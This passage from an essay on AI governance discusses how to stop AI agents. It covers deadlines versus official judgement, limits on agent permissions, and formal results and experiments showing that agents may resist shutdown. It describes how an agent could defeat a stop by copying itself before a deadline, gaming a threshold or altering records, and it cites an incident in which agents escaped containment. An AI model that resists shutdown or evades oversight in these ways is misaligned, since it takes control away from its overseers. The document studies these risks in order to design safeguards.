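### Attacks that finish before the deadline

Suppose a danger does all 100 units of its damage on the first day. The day-3 deadline prevents none of it and still stops some harmless activity, so the average loss is 23.6, compared with 21.2 for waiting. A decision at the end of day 1 would also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face was close to this case, since the agents gained control of several groups of machines within hours.

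Perez finds existing law weak against catastrophes that unfold before a court or agency can assemble the evidence, and similarly weak against small harms that somebody must interrupt before they add up. A deadline can help with the small harms because it forces somebody to look at a problem that never seems urgent, but it doesn't help with the fast catastrophes.

Rail regulation suggests a different approach. Perez observes that no law can shorten the distance a train needs to stop, but regulators can limit its speed and require space between trains so that it can stop in time. The equivalent for AI agents is to limit the damage they can do before a person can respond. If staff need 30 minutes to answer an alert, the agents should not hold passwords that would let them take over another company's servers in 20 minutes.

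The choice between a fixed deadline and judgement is then made before the agents start. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it an irreversible decision to let a system act faster than people can respond, and they would require two people to approve it in advance. They would also give every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless somebody renewed it, even if nobody had detected a fault. A fast agent could still do damage well before this fixed deadline.

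Many companies would first have to find their agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents that nobody had approved, and only about one in five had a process for retiring them. They treat these figures as rough, because a company that sells control tools paid for the survey.

### Agents that work against a stop

A train resists stopping only through its momentum, but Perez argues that a capable AI agent could understand the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it. He reviews theoretical results on why this might happen, including Elliott Thornley's proof that agents satisfying seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, or to get someone to press it, even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen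 this incentive.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that repeated interruptions can teach a reinforcement learning system to avoid or seek interruption, and that only some learning methods prevent this. Regular shutdown drills could therefore have the same effect on agents that continue to learn from them.

Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that a designer cannot make an agent always obey by using an ordinary scale of rewards, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing a task. The designer must instead rank obeying the stop command above every other goal. Even then, they note, the surrounding infrastructure has to cope with the stop and reach a safe state.

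These proofs concern idealised agents, and today's models may not meet the proofs' conditions. But Perez also cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. The July incident is better evidence that agents can get around containment than that they will resist a shutdown order.

An agent that resists being stopped would cause problems for every kind of trigger. If it could read the rule, it might copy itself elsewhere before a known deadline or keep a measured quantity just below the threshold. It would find an official's judgement harder to predict, but it could mislead her by altering the records she relies on. The trigger should therefore depend on evidence that the agent cannot create or change. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the system monitoring an agent, and never the agent, should record the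 agent's actions. There should also be a way to stop the agent that is outside its control, such as withdrawing its passwords or shutting down its servers.

### Three duties to prepare for a stop

Perez proposes three legal duties and powers that would reduce the risk of a dangerous system running on because nobody can stop it.

The first is a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it, from the model to the power supply. This would address missing technology, the most common gap he found in incidents involving agentic systems. It would also let an official order a stop without knowing how to build the mechanism. But the mechanism has to work under realistic conditions, and Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A sensible version of the duty would therefore include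 drills observed by an outsider, with precautions to keep the agents from learning from them.

Perez would also give public authorities an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. Officials could use it if a developer refused to act or if its agents had tampered with the developer's own controls. A cloud company could carry out the order by shutting down servers, without understanding the model. But shutting down servers may also interrupt service for unrelated customers. In the worked example, this counts as a disruptive stop, so judgement suits it better than an automatic deadline does. The cloud company may also have interests of its own, as Amazon does through its investment in Anthropic.

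His third proposal is to give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence that a stop must be based on. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such access would improve their judgement. The right would be most valuable before drastic measures, when better judgement can prevent the most harm. It would also reduce a developer's real authority, because officials would no longer have to accept the developer's account of whether a repair had worked.

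Perez expects some stops to fail anyway, because they may come too late, halt only part of a system or meet resistance. He therefore adds a second layer of safeguards, including backup ways to stop a system, fallbacks that do not depend on AI, and measures to contain and repair harm already under way. He compares adding this layer to adapting to climate change as well as trying to limit it. In both layers, he wants the risk of stopping too little weighed against the risk of stopping too much.

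The fallbacks would also make automatic pauses more practical. If a hospital's staff can sort urgent messages by hand for a day, pausing the model is much less disruptive. A regulator could then set a short deadline for the pause even if it knew little about the model.
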